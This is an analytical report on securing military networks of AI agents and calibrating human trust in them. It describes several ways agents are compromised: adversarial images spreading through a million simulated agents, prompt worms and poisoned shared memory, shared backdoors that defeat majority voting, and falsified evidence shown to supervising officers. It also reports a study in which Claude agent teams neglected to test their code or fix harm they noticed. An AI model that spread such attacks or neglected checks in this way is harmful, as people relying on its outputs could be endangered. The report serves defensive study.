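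To compare these options, Artz and colleagues measure information assurance by the integrity of the messages that agents receive in a given state of the network. In a simple example of such a measure, headquarters sends 100 messages an hour to each of three battalions, A, B and C, through two relay trucks. A and B can reach both relays, but C is in a valley and can reach only relay 1. Relay 1 is faster and normally carries all the messages. The enemy captures it and alters one message in five.

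| Response | A and B together receive | C receives | Intact, as a share of messages sent | Intact, as a share of messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 160 intact, 40 altered | 80 intact, 20 altered | 80% | 80% |
| Reroute A and B | 200 intact | 80 intact, 20 altered | 93% | 93% |
| Remove relay 1 | 200 intact | Nothing | 67% | 100% |

Rerouting is the best choice if undelivered messages count as failures. If only delivered messages count, removal gets a perfect score, even though it cuts battalion C off from headquarters. Neither column reflects what the messages contain. One altered order could send C into an ambush, and C would then have been safer receiving no messages and following its standing orders.

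Digital signatures make it safer to keep the relay. C would reject the 20 altered messages and act on the other 80. The enemy could still delay or discard messages and see who is talking to whom, but a cut-off unit may accept those risks. Signatures help much less if the compromised host is the headquarters server, because the false messages may then carry valid signatures.

*Network Awareness for Mobile Agents on Ad Hoc Networks* (Peysakhov, Artz and colleagues, 2004) developed the idea into a way for agents to choose routes. The researchers tried it on Drexel University's Secure Wireless Agent Testbed, which *Secure Mobile Agents on Ad Hoc Wireless Networks* (Sultanik, Artz and colleagues) describes as dozens of handheld computers and laptops running hundreds of agents. Peysakhov's team found that agents that took the network's condition into account made the system more efficient and better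 able to survive.

A network can also trust an agent partially. In *Securing Military Decision Making in a Network-Centric Environment*, a doctoral thesis funded by the Finnish Defence Forces, Candolin (2005) proposed a model of "incomplete trust" for coping with compromised nodes. For example, a brigade might let a suspect relay keep carrying weather reports but send orders by a slower route.

### Provoking false alarms

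Artz and colleagues assume that the network has already identified the intruder. In practice, the brigade's detector may be wrong. If 2 of the brigade's 200 hosts are compromised, and the detector flags 90% of compromised hosts and 5% of healthy ones, it will flag about 2 compromised hosts and 10 healthy ones. Software that removed every flagged host would remove about five healthy hosts for each compromised one.

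Ordinary security software has disabled healthy computers by mistake. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus program mistook a core Windows file for a virus and quarantined it. Thousands of computers kept restarting or lost their network connection.

That was an accident, but an enemy can cause false alarms on purpose. A captured host can falsely report that its healthy neighbours are compromised, and jamming can make a good relay look faulty. Similarly, many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, which lets anyone who knows the user name lock out the owner. If the brigade's software removes hosts automatically, the enemy may be able to cut off battalion C without capturing relay 1, by making the relay look captured so that the software removes it.

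The brigade can reduce this risk by demanding more evidence for responses that are harder to undo. Rerouting is easy to reverse, so a single alarm may justify it, but removal should require evidence from hosts that observed the problem separately. Before removing a host, the software should work out which units would lose contact. A limit on automatic removals, say two an hour, would stop a flood of false alarms from dismantling the network, although an enemy who captured five hosts at once would keep some of them for a while. Above the limit a person has to decide, which raises the question of who has the authority to order a shutdown.

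### How many liars can a group outvote?

Often the brigade will know that something is wrong without knowing which agent is responsible. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component may send false messages or contradictory messages to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. The honest generals must all settle on the same order, and if the commander is honest, it must be the order the commander sent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that without signed messages this takes at least 3f + 1 generals, where f is the number of traitors.

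Three participants cannot be sure of agreeing if one of them may lie. Suppose headquarters sends a route to agents A and B, which then compare what they heard. A heard "north" from headquarters, but B claims that headquarters said "south". Either B is lying or headquarters sent two different orders, and A sees the same messages in both cases. A has to go north, because B may be the liar and headquarters honest. But if headquarters is the liar, B has to go south for the same reason, and the two honest agents take different roads.

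With four participants, the honest ones can outvote one liar. Headquarters sends the route to agents A, B and C. Each agent forwards what it received to the other two, then follows the majority of its three versions. If headquarters sends "north" and C lies, A and B still each have two copies of "north". If headquarters lies by sending "north" to two agents and "south" to the third, all three agents end up with the same three versions and go north. Headquarters sends three messages and the agents send six, for a total of nine.

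A network needs at least seven participants to tolerate two liars. Six are too few because they could form three pairs, with both liars in one pair, which recreates the problem of three participants with one liar. The seven agents also need another round, in which they forward what the others said they had heard. The original method takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages to settle one order, which is a lot for units trying to limit their radio use.

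Signatures make agreement much easier. B cannot forge a "south" order from headquarters, and if headquarters signs both orders, A and B can compare them, see that headquarters lied, and fall back on a default. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that with unforgeable signatures the honest participants can agree however many liars there are. But their result assumes that messages arrive within a known time. Under jamming, an agent can't distinguish a liar that withholds messages from an honest agent whose messages are late, so protocols designed for unpredictable delays generally need 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f liars, even with signatures.

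These protocols get agents to agree, but what they agree on can be false. If headquarters passes on, unaltered, the captured camera's false picture of the northern bridge, every agent will accept the same false map.

### Three copies of the same mistake

To catch false information as well, the brigade can ask several agents to judge the evidence separately and take a majority vote. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the bridge is intact, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

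3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. If they all share one flaw that causes every error, they are wrong together, and the majority is wrong 5% of the time. The brigade has then paid for three agents and got the reliability of one.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. The middle row of this table assumes that a shared flaw makes every agent wrong 1% of the time and that the rest of each agent's 5% error rate comes from independent mistakes.

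| Source of errors | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| One-fifth from a shared flaw | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| All from a shared flaw | 5% | 5% |

Even a small shared flaw doubles the error rate of three agents, and adding more voters can never bring it below 1%.

Agents that use the same language model have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots and backdoors. Voting removes some of the errors caused by randomness in their word choice, but not the errors built into the model. The 5% is also an average over ordinary questions. An enemy looks for an input that fools the model, and that input will probably fool most of the copies. If all seven agents use a model with a backdoor, it could make them all send false messages, and the 3f + 1 rule would then offer no protection.

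Using different models helps, but the replayed attacks in the study by Dziemian and colleagues show that models from different companies also share weaknesses. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found a similar problem in conventional software. They compared 27 separately written versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A driver who can see the bridge would be a better third voter than another model.

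### How bad information spreads

A compromised agent can affect other agents without breaking into their hosts, because they read what it writes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that agents need free-form communication to handle varied tasks, but that it also lets jailbreaks, false information and poisoned data pass between them. The threats listed in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) include "prompt worms", hostile text that makes each agent that reads it pass it on, and poisoned memory that several agents share.

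Existing guidance covers such threats unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and the best, from the software-security organisation OWASP, covered 65.3%. A toolkit from the Pentagon's AI office scored highest on development and operation. A generative AI system first suggested the threats and an expert then reviewed them, so the scores show gaps in the guidance but are weak evidence of how common the attacks are.

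Simulations suggest that a compromise can spread extremely fast. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated a million agents that chatted in random pairs and could pass images to each other. One image, designed to make the agents misbehave, reached nearly all of them in about 30 rounds. Even if every infected agent had infected a new one each round, this would have taken 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. However, the agents all used the same model, and the attackers had tuned the image to it, so the result also illustrates the risk of a shared flaw.

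How far a false claim spreads depends mainly on how many agents read each message and how likely each reader is to repeat it. If five agents read each message and each has a 10% chance of repeating the claim, one spreader creates half a new spreader on average, and the claim dies out after about two spreaders, including the first. If 20 agents read each message, with the same chance of repeating it, each spreader creates two more on average, and the fifth step adds 32. Writing the claim in a shared notebook has the same effect as sending it to everyone who reads the notebook.

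The pattern of connections therefore matters as well as their number. *NetSafe* (2024), by Yu and colleagues, compared several patterns and found that highly connected networks of agents were more vulnerable to the spread of attacks. A hub can filter what the other agents send, but a compromised hub can spread an attack to all of them directly. The brigade's fusion agent is a hub because every plan depends on its map.

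The brigade can restrict which agents read each other's output and still have many radio routes between its hosts. Those routes matter, because one more link would have saved battalion C in the relay truck example. Extra relays do little to spread a false claim, because they carry messages without acting on them.

### When checking is nobody's job

An uncompromised agent may still let a false claim pass because checking it isn't part of its task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight coders that all used the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or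 less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 patients who had sepsis, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, a team of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but 5 points or less for two weaker ones. On another task, in which a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the team's results on a different task.

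The transcripts suggest that the gap between teams and single agents comes from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker on the recommender, with consistent evidence for only one model.

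Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. Teams whose members reviewed each other's work still did worse than single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only with some models. On the sepsis task, teams also still did worse when every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety.

In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements of the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, but left a gap of 8 points on the recommender with one model. The lead helped mainly by getting the team to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document on its own did not increase testing, but seems to have made the agents more cautious in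 their own parts of the work.

The study covered only Claude models and had no attacker, so it does not show that a safety lead can stop a deliberate deception. But it describes a failure that an enemy could exploit. The planning agent might notice that the camera on the northern bridge has shown no traffic for six hours, but its task is to plan routes, so it plans one over the bridge. A safety lead's job would include asking why there has been no traffic. An agent that can change everything is also an attractive target, so the brigade might let its safety lead stop a plan and call the officer, but not rewrite the plan.

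### UltraLog and its successors

In *Ultra Log* (2000), a call for proposals with about $90 million to spend over four years, DARPA asked for a logistics system of more than 1,000 agents that could work through 180 days of sustained military operations. If the system lost up to 45% of its information infrastructure, it was to lose no more than 20% of its capabilities and 30% of its performance. Red teams would attack the system to test it, and DARPA also invited proposals for hostile agents that would infiltrate the network and disrupt it from inside.

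*A Framework to Control Emergent Survivability of Multi Agent Systems* (Helsinger, Kleinmann and Brinn, 2004) describes a prototype in which 1,092 agents on 85 machines produced a supply plan with more than 250,000 elements. The designers assumed that they could neither anticipate every failure nor block every attack, so they tried to limit damage to small parts of the system and keep the whole stable. Software measured how complete, correct and timely the plan was, and control loops adjusted single agents, machines, groups and the whole network. Each machine had a playbook of responses, such as switching to a different way of working if its processor was overloaded and planning was falling behind. The system also shifted or dropped work and recovered automatically when it lost agents or machines.

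Helsinger and colleagues describe these defences but do not report how well they worked against the red teams, so UltraLog is better evidence for a design than for the 45% target. The response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 looked like an ideal use for UltraLog, but the technology was not in wider use, which *Darpa's Crisis Code* (2005) describes as regrettable.

UltraLog's 45% target concerned lost infrastructure, and lying agents are harder to survive than missing ones. In a network of 1,092 agents, 45% is about 491, but without signatures the 3f + 1 rule allows at most 363 lying agents. UltraLog did sign its messages, which helps against forgery but not against a hostile insider with a valid key.

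*Effective Monitoring of a Survivable Distributed Networked Information System* (Rubel, Atighetchi and colleagues, 2008) reports that DARPA challenged researchers in 2002 to show that an existing system could survive an unrestricted attack by a red team with the abilities of a nation state. In a keynote talk, Sanders said that a system for distributing messages to subscribers was required to keep all its critical functions during a sustained attack that a red team had spent three months planning, and to detect 95% of large attacks within ten minutes. If language-model agents exchange messages every ten seconds, they can pass on a false claim 60 times in those ten minutes.

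DARPA has now returned to the problem with a programme called DICE, which it says seeks resilient groups of AI agents that coordinate without central control. DARPA's *DICE Proposers Day 2026* (2026) argues that central coordination slows agents' adaptation and becomes too complex as their number grows. According to The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents*, the first phase will compare about 500 decentralised agents with centrally directed systems. The second will have 5,000 agents, some of which may fail, receive deceptive information or act as traitors. The last will have 100,000 agents and a million interactions.

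That is only ten interactions per agent, the same ratio as in the earlier phases. Ten may be enough to test whether a large group can coordinate, but a brigade's agents would exchange far more messages in a campaign, and a slow infection might not show up within ten.

### Recovery

UltraLog's automatic recovery suits a host that the enemy has destroyed, but not a compromised agent, because moving the agent to a healthy server would also move the false rule in its notes.

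The first step is to quarantine the compromised planning agent. The dispatch agent stops accepting the planning agent's proposals, and the server cuts the planning agent's links to the rest of the network. It is often better to leave the isolated agent switched on for a while, because a shutdown would erase its working memory, which may contain the text an attacker used to take control of it. The brigade still needs fuel during the quarantine, so if no one on the staff can plan a convoy by hand and there is no standby agent, the officer will be tempted to reconnect the suspect one.

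The next step is a known-good restart, in which technicians rebuild the agent from a signed offline copy, compare the model's fingerprint with the original, and issue new keys, since the enemy may have the old ones. The copy has to predate the compromise, but it will still contain any backdoor that was in the model when it arrived. The technicians also have to remove the flat-tyre report from the files before they reconnect the agent, or it may read the report and adopt the false rule again within minutes.

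Shared memory is harder to clean. Deleting the false rule is easy once someone has found it, but other agents may have read it and written notes of their own. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 notes, and in each session an agent reads 20 of them at random and writes a new one. If one note is false, a session has a 2% chance of reading it. The note the agent then writes is suspect, because nobody can be sure which of the 20 notes influenced it. At first, the number of suspect notes doubles about every 35 sessions, though most of them will be correct. If every note lists its sources, technicians can set the suspect ones aside and have a clean agent rebuild them from the original reports, leaving out those from the captured tablet.

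The brigade also has to find the decisions it already made on false data. Suppose a driver last confirmed by voice at 01:20 that the tablet was in friendly hands. The flat-tyre report came at 02:10, six tankers left for the southern road at 04:00, and a patrol found the empty truck at 04:25. The search has to start from 01:20, the earliest the enemy could have had the tablet, and cover every plan that used a report the tablet sent after that. The tankers are the most urgent because they are still on the road and can be stopped, while fuel forecasts and the next day's plans can wait.

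For each of the other plans, the brigade can run a clean planning agent several times without the tablet's reports, because a language model's answers vary. If the runs recommend the same route as before, the plan can probably stand. If they recommend a different one, the officer should review the plan. Some decisions can't be reversed. If fuel has gone to the wrong battalion, the brigade has to send another convoy, and if an ally has received the false map, the brigade has to send a correction. Recall orders and corrections need signatures as much as the original orders did, because an enemy that can forge a recall can stop a convoy wherever it likes.

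## Why do people misjudge how far to trust automated agents?

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on a person, such as the officer who approves a convoy or the driver who stops to ask about the road. That person has to know when to trust the agent. In the supply example, the officer followed the procedure both times and still approved disastrous routes.

### Calibrated trust

A person's trust in an agent is calibrated if it matches how reliable the agent is at the given task. Suppose the planning agent's routes are nearly always sound in dry weather but often fail after heavy rain. A well-calibrated officer approves the routes quickly when the weather has been dry, but checks with the engineers first after heavy rain.

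Over-reliance means trusting the agent more than its performance justifies. The usual cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes between the resulting errors of commission, in which an officer acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which an officer does nothing because the software raised no alarm.

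Under-reliance means rejecting sound advice. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the software does better. The same officer can show both over-reliance and under-reliance in one night, by accepting a bad route because the proposal is well written and rejecting a good fuel forecast because last week's was wrong.

People can calibrate their trust in an agent only if they know how well it performs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* about agents whose behaviour changes in service, and warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight.

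### How supervision decays

People pay less attention to software that is nearly always right. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, studies consistently found more automation bias when the software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People are also more likely to miss problems that are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An officer whose agent makes one bad proposal in a hundred has a similar task. It is fairly sensible to relax after a hundred checks find nothing, so ordering the officer to stay alert is unlikely to help for long.

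Supervisors also lose their own knowledge of the situation. An officer who only approves convoy plans has less reason than one who makes them by hand to learn which bridge is weak or which battalion exaggerates its needs, and may lack that knowledge when the agent fails. Skills fade too. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that officers controlling Patriot air-defence missiles had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

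Approval can become routine when there are many requests. An officer who reviews 40 proposals in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, but only one minute if there are 480. A tired officer will tend to approve a proposal if approving takes a click while refusing means finding another plan.

Finally, the officer often sees only the evidence that the agent selected, and a polished document can hide how weak that evidence is. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report about an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command in spring 2026. The analyst gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly identified the material as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air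 before officials looked into the source and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the sources' account is right, the second use of AI did as much harm as the first. Commanders had learned to trust reports in that format because trained analysts were normally responsible for them.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

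According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Tornado inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an identification signal, to which friendly aircraft are supposed to reply automatically, and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

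Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors were to blame: the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, the Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the rules of engagement did too little to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure in the identification equipment, which the Tornado's crew had thought was working. The Patriot battery was operating alone because vital parts of its communications system were still in transit, and FlightGlobal described its operators as newly trained.

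The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries worked well against ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

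With those numbers, operators have reason to be sceptical of even an excellent classifier. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be about friendly aircraft. The crews had good reason to trust the software on ballistic missiles, but much less on everything else.

Organisations can cause people to misjudge how far to trust software, so it would be unfair to blame gullible operators. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation that wrote them is at fault. Hawley (2017), who led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootings, argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

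### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner's flight accurately. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show a steady climb and a Mode III identification signal throughout. But people in the ship's control room reported a Mode II signal, with a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and believed the aircraft was descending towards them. Another American ship, USS Sides, identified it as non-hostile seconds before the launch.

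Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The published evidence is weaker than their claim. As Snopes points out, both military and civilian aircraft used Mode III, so the signal was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one. The confusion in the control room also does not look much like distrust of a computer. The crew were under attack and expected a fighter, and they seem to have lost track of what their consoles were showing.

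The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) noted the crew's errors but did not blame the captain or crew for the outcome. The display design made the crew's task harder, because they had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display.

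| | Tornado, 2003 | Flight 655, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The missile criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado, whose identification equipment had failed | The data was correct, but the display made a climb hard to see |
| Crew | Accepted the software's classification and fired within the rules | Reported a code and a descent that the recordings do not show |
| Organisation | Trained operators to trust the software, wrote weak rules and deployed a battery without its communications | Put captains under pressure to fire early after a missile killed 37 sailors on USS Stark in 1987 |

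A general order to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655, whose passengers would have lived if the ship's crew had relied on the recorded data.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

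Bloomberg published the most detailed account, which several outlets have summarised. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it that way. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

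US forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, and officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, planners used Maven to reduce much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

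Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The company has since added tools to Maven that re-examine intelligence and look for inconsistencies. If Palantir's reply and the officials' account are both accurate, which is possible, staff relied on Maven to catch flaws in the intelligence that Palantir says it was not responsible for finding.

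Other sources give AI a smaller role in the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably an ordinary human mistake rather than new technology. They said that the language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones.

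No public evidence shows that software decided to attack the school, and the outdated record could have misled staff working entirely by hand. More plausibly, the software helped people work too fast to find the error and led some of them to think it had already checked for errors. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is impossible to judge how much this contributed to the attack.

### What experiments have measured

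Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

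People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20% of the time when the advice came from the AI. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

The curve shows how willing people were to change their minds, and some were right to do so. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

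Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and AI background.

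This is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers from a selective academy and took the test three years after the civilians.

The study also reports frequent distrust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high, because the civilian count seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. It covers 1,592 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design should produce.

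Stronger evidence of under-reliance comes from other fields. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People seemed to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

Neither aircraft study used a real AI system, and a "friendly" label differs from a language model's well-written argument for taking the southern road. Some experiments with doctors come closer. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers prompted GPT-4 carefully when testing it alone, and the doctors may not have done the same, but the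 doctors evidently got little benefit from a very capable adviser.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan found the opposite problem, too much trust. Researchers gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases, but for half of the doctors they planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group's average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

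### What a human check is worth

If an agent errs in a fraction e of cases and the officer catches a fraction c of the errors, the share of proposals that are wrong and get through is

e × (1 − c).

| Agent's error rate | Officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

In the last row, the agent has improved so much that the officer has stopped checking its work closely. The agent's error rate has fallen by more than half, yet more errors reach the trucks than when the agent was worse and the officer was alert.

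The formula leaves out good proposals that the officer rejects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and a very distrustful officer catches 45 of them but also rejects 380 of the 950 good ones. The officer replaces all 425 with hurried plans, one in five of which is wrong. That adds 85 wrong plans to the five bad proposals the officer missed, so 9% of the final plans are wrong, compared with 5% without any human check.

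The catch rate also depends on what the officer can see, because the officer needs evidence that a route is bad, such as a map that shows the bridge down. An attacker who controls what the officer sees can remove that evidence. Suppose that 40 of the 50 bad proposals are ordinary mistakes that the map exposes, and that an enemy caused the other ten and falsified the map to match. An officer who catches 80% of the ordinary mistakes and none of the enemy's lets through 8 + 10 = 18. The overall catch rate drops from 80% to 64%, although the officer is as careful as before. The enemy's ten are also likely to do the most damage, because the enemy chooses where they lead.

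The officer would not find any of them by studying the same map for longer. The enemy can also make ordinary mistakes harder to catch by flooding the brigade with urgent requests, which leaves the officer less time for each.

### Which remedies work

Training helps if it gives people experience of the system failing. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, operators who had encountered failures during training later checked the software's diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong one. General instruction about AI seems less dependable, as the doctors in Pakistan showed. After the Patriot shootings, Army researchers recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise a crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. More expertise is expensive and reduces the staff savings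 that often motivate automation.

Explanations don't always help people judge when to trust an AI. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's reasons made them more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any route, so the risk of accepting a wrong answer is probably greater with these agents. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically and verify the answer. The planning agent could show the officer the time and source of the last report on each bridge, and ask the officer to choose a road before revealing its own choice.

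Telling users how uncertain a system is can help if the wording is clear and the estimate is honest. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less inclined to agree with a language model's medical answers and more accurate overall. The phrases reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. The West Point cadets also responded to signals about reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration among the cadets, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more reliable. A supplier or an intruder could exploit this kind of trust by falsely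 labelling a system as well tested.

Planting test errors addresses the problem of rare failures. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine, then tell the staff what they have seen or missed. A brigade could occasionally insert a route over a bridge that everyone knows is closed. This would keep officers in practice and measure how often they catch errors, which the brigade would otherwise have to guess. Software has to withdraw the false plan as soon as the officer responds, or a convoy may act on it. Officers might also learn to recognise the tests, so catching planted errors does not guarantee that they would catch errors introduced by an enemy.

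Independent sources are the best protection against an attacker who controls what the screen shows. In the supply example, a call to a patrol near the bridge would have exposed the captured camera's false picture. A second officer reading the same screen adds much less protection. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were no less prone to automation bias than people working alone. Palantir's new tools for re-examining intelligence have reportedly found some anomalies, but they may also miss an error if every record they check repeats it. Checking with an outside source takes time, so a brigade has to reserve it for the decisions that matter most.

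Recording rejections helps in two ways. Skitka and colleagues found in a separate study that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The record also lets the brigade compare the officer's judgment with the outcome. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without assessing the effects of operations involving AI, nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse.

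The brigade needs to record approvals as well as rejections, because a night without rejections could mean that the agent performed very well or that the officer was too tired to check its work. It should also require a short explanation for both, since a busy officer has one more reason to approve if only rejections require typing.

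## Which decisions can be delegated, and how can the limits be enforced?

An officer who checks the evidence and records a reason for each decision can handle a few dozen proposals in a shift, but a network of agents can produce thousands. The brigade therefore has to choose in advance which decisions its agents may take alone and make sure they cannot take any others, whatever input a language model receives or output it produces.

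### Choosing what to delegate

Whether to delegate a decision to a software agent depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether anyone could reverse it, how long the decision can wait, whether an enemy can influence what the agent reads, and whether a person would judge better.

Simple arithmetic connects most of these. Let H be the harm from a wrong decision and D the harm from waiting for a person. On average, delegation does less harm if

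(agent's error rate − officer's error rate) × H < D.

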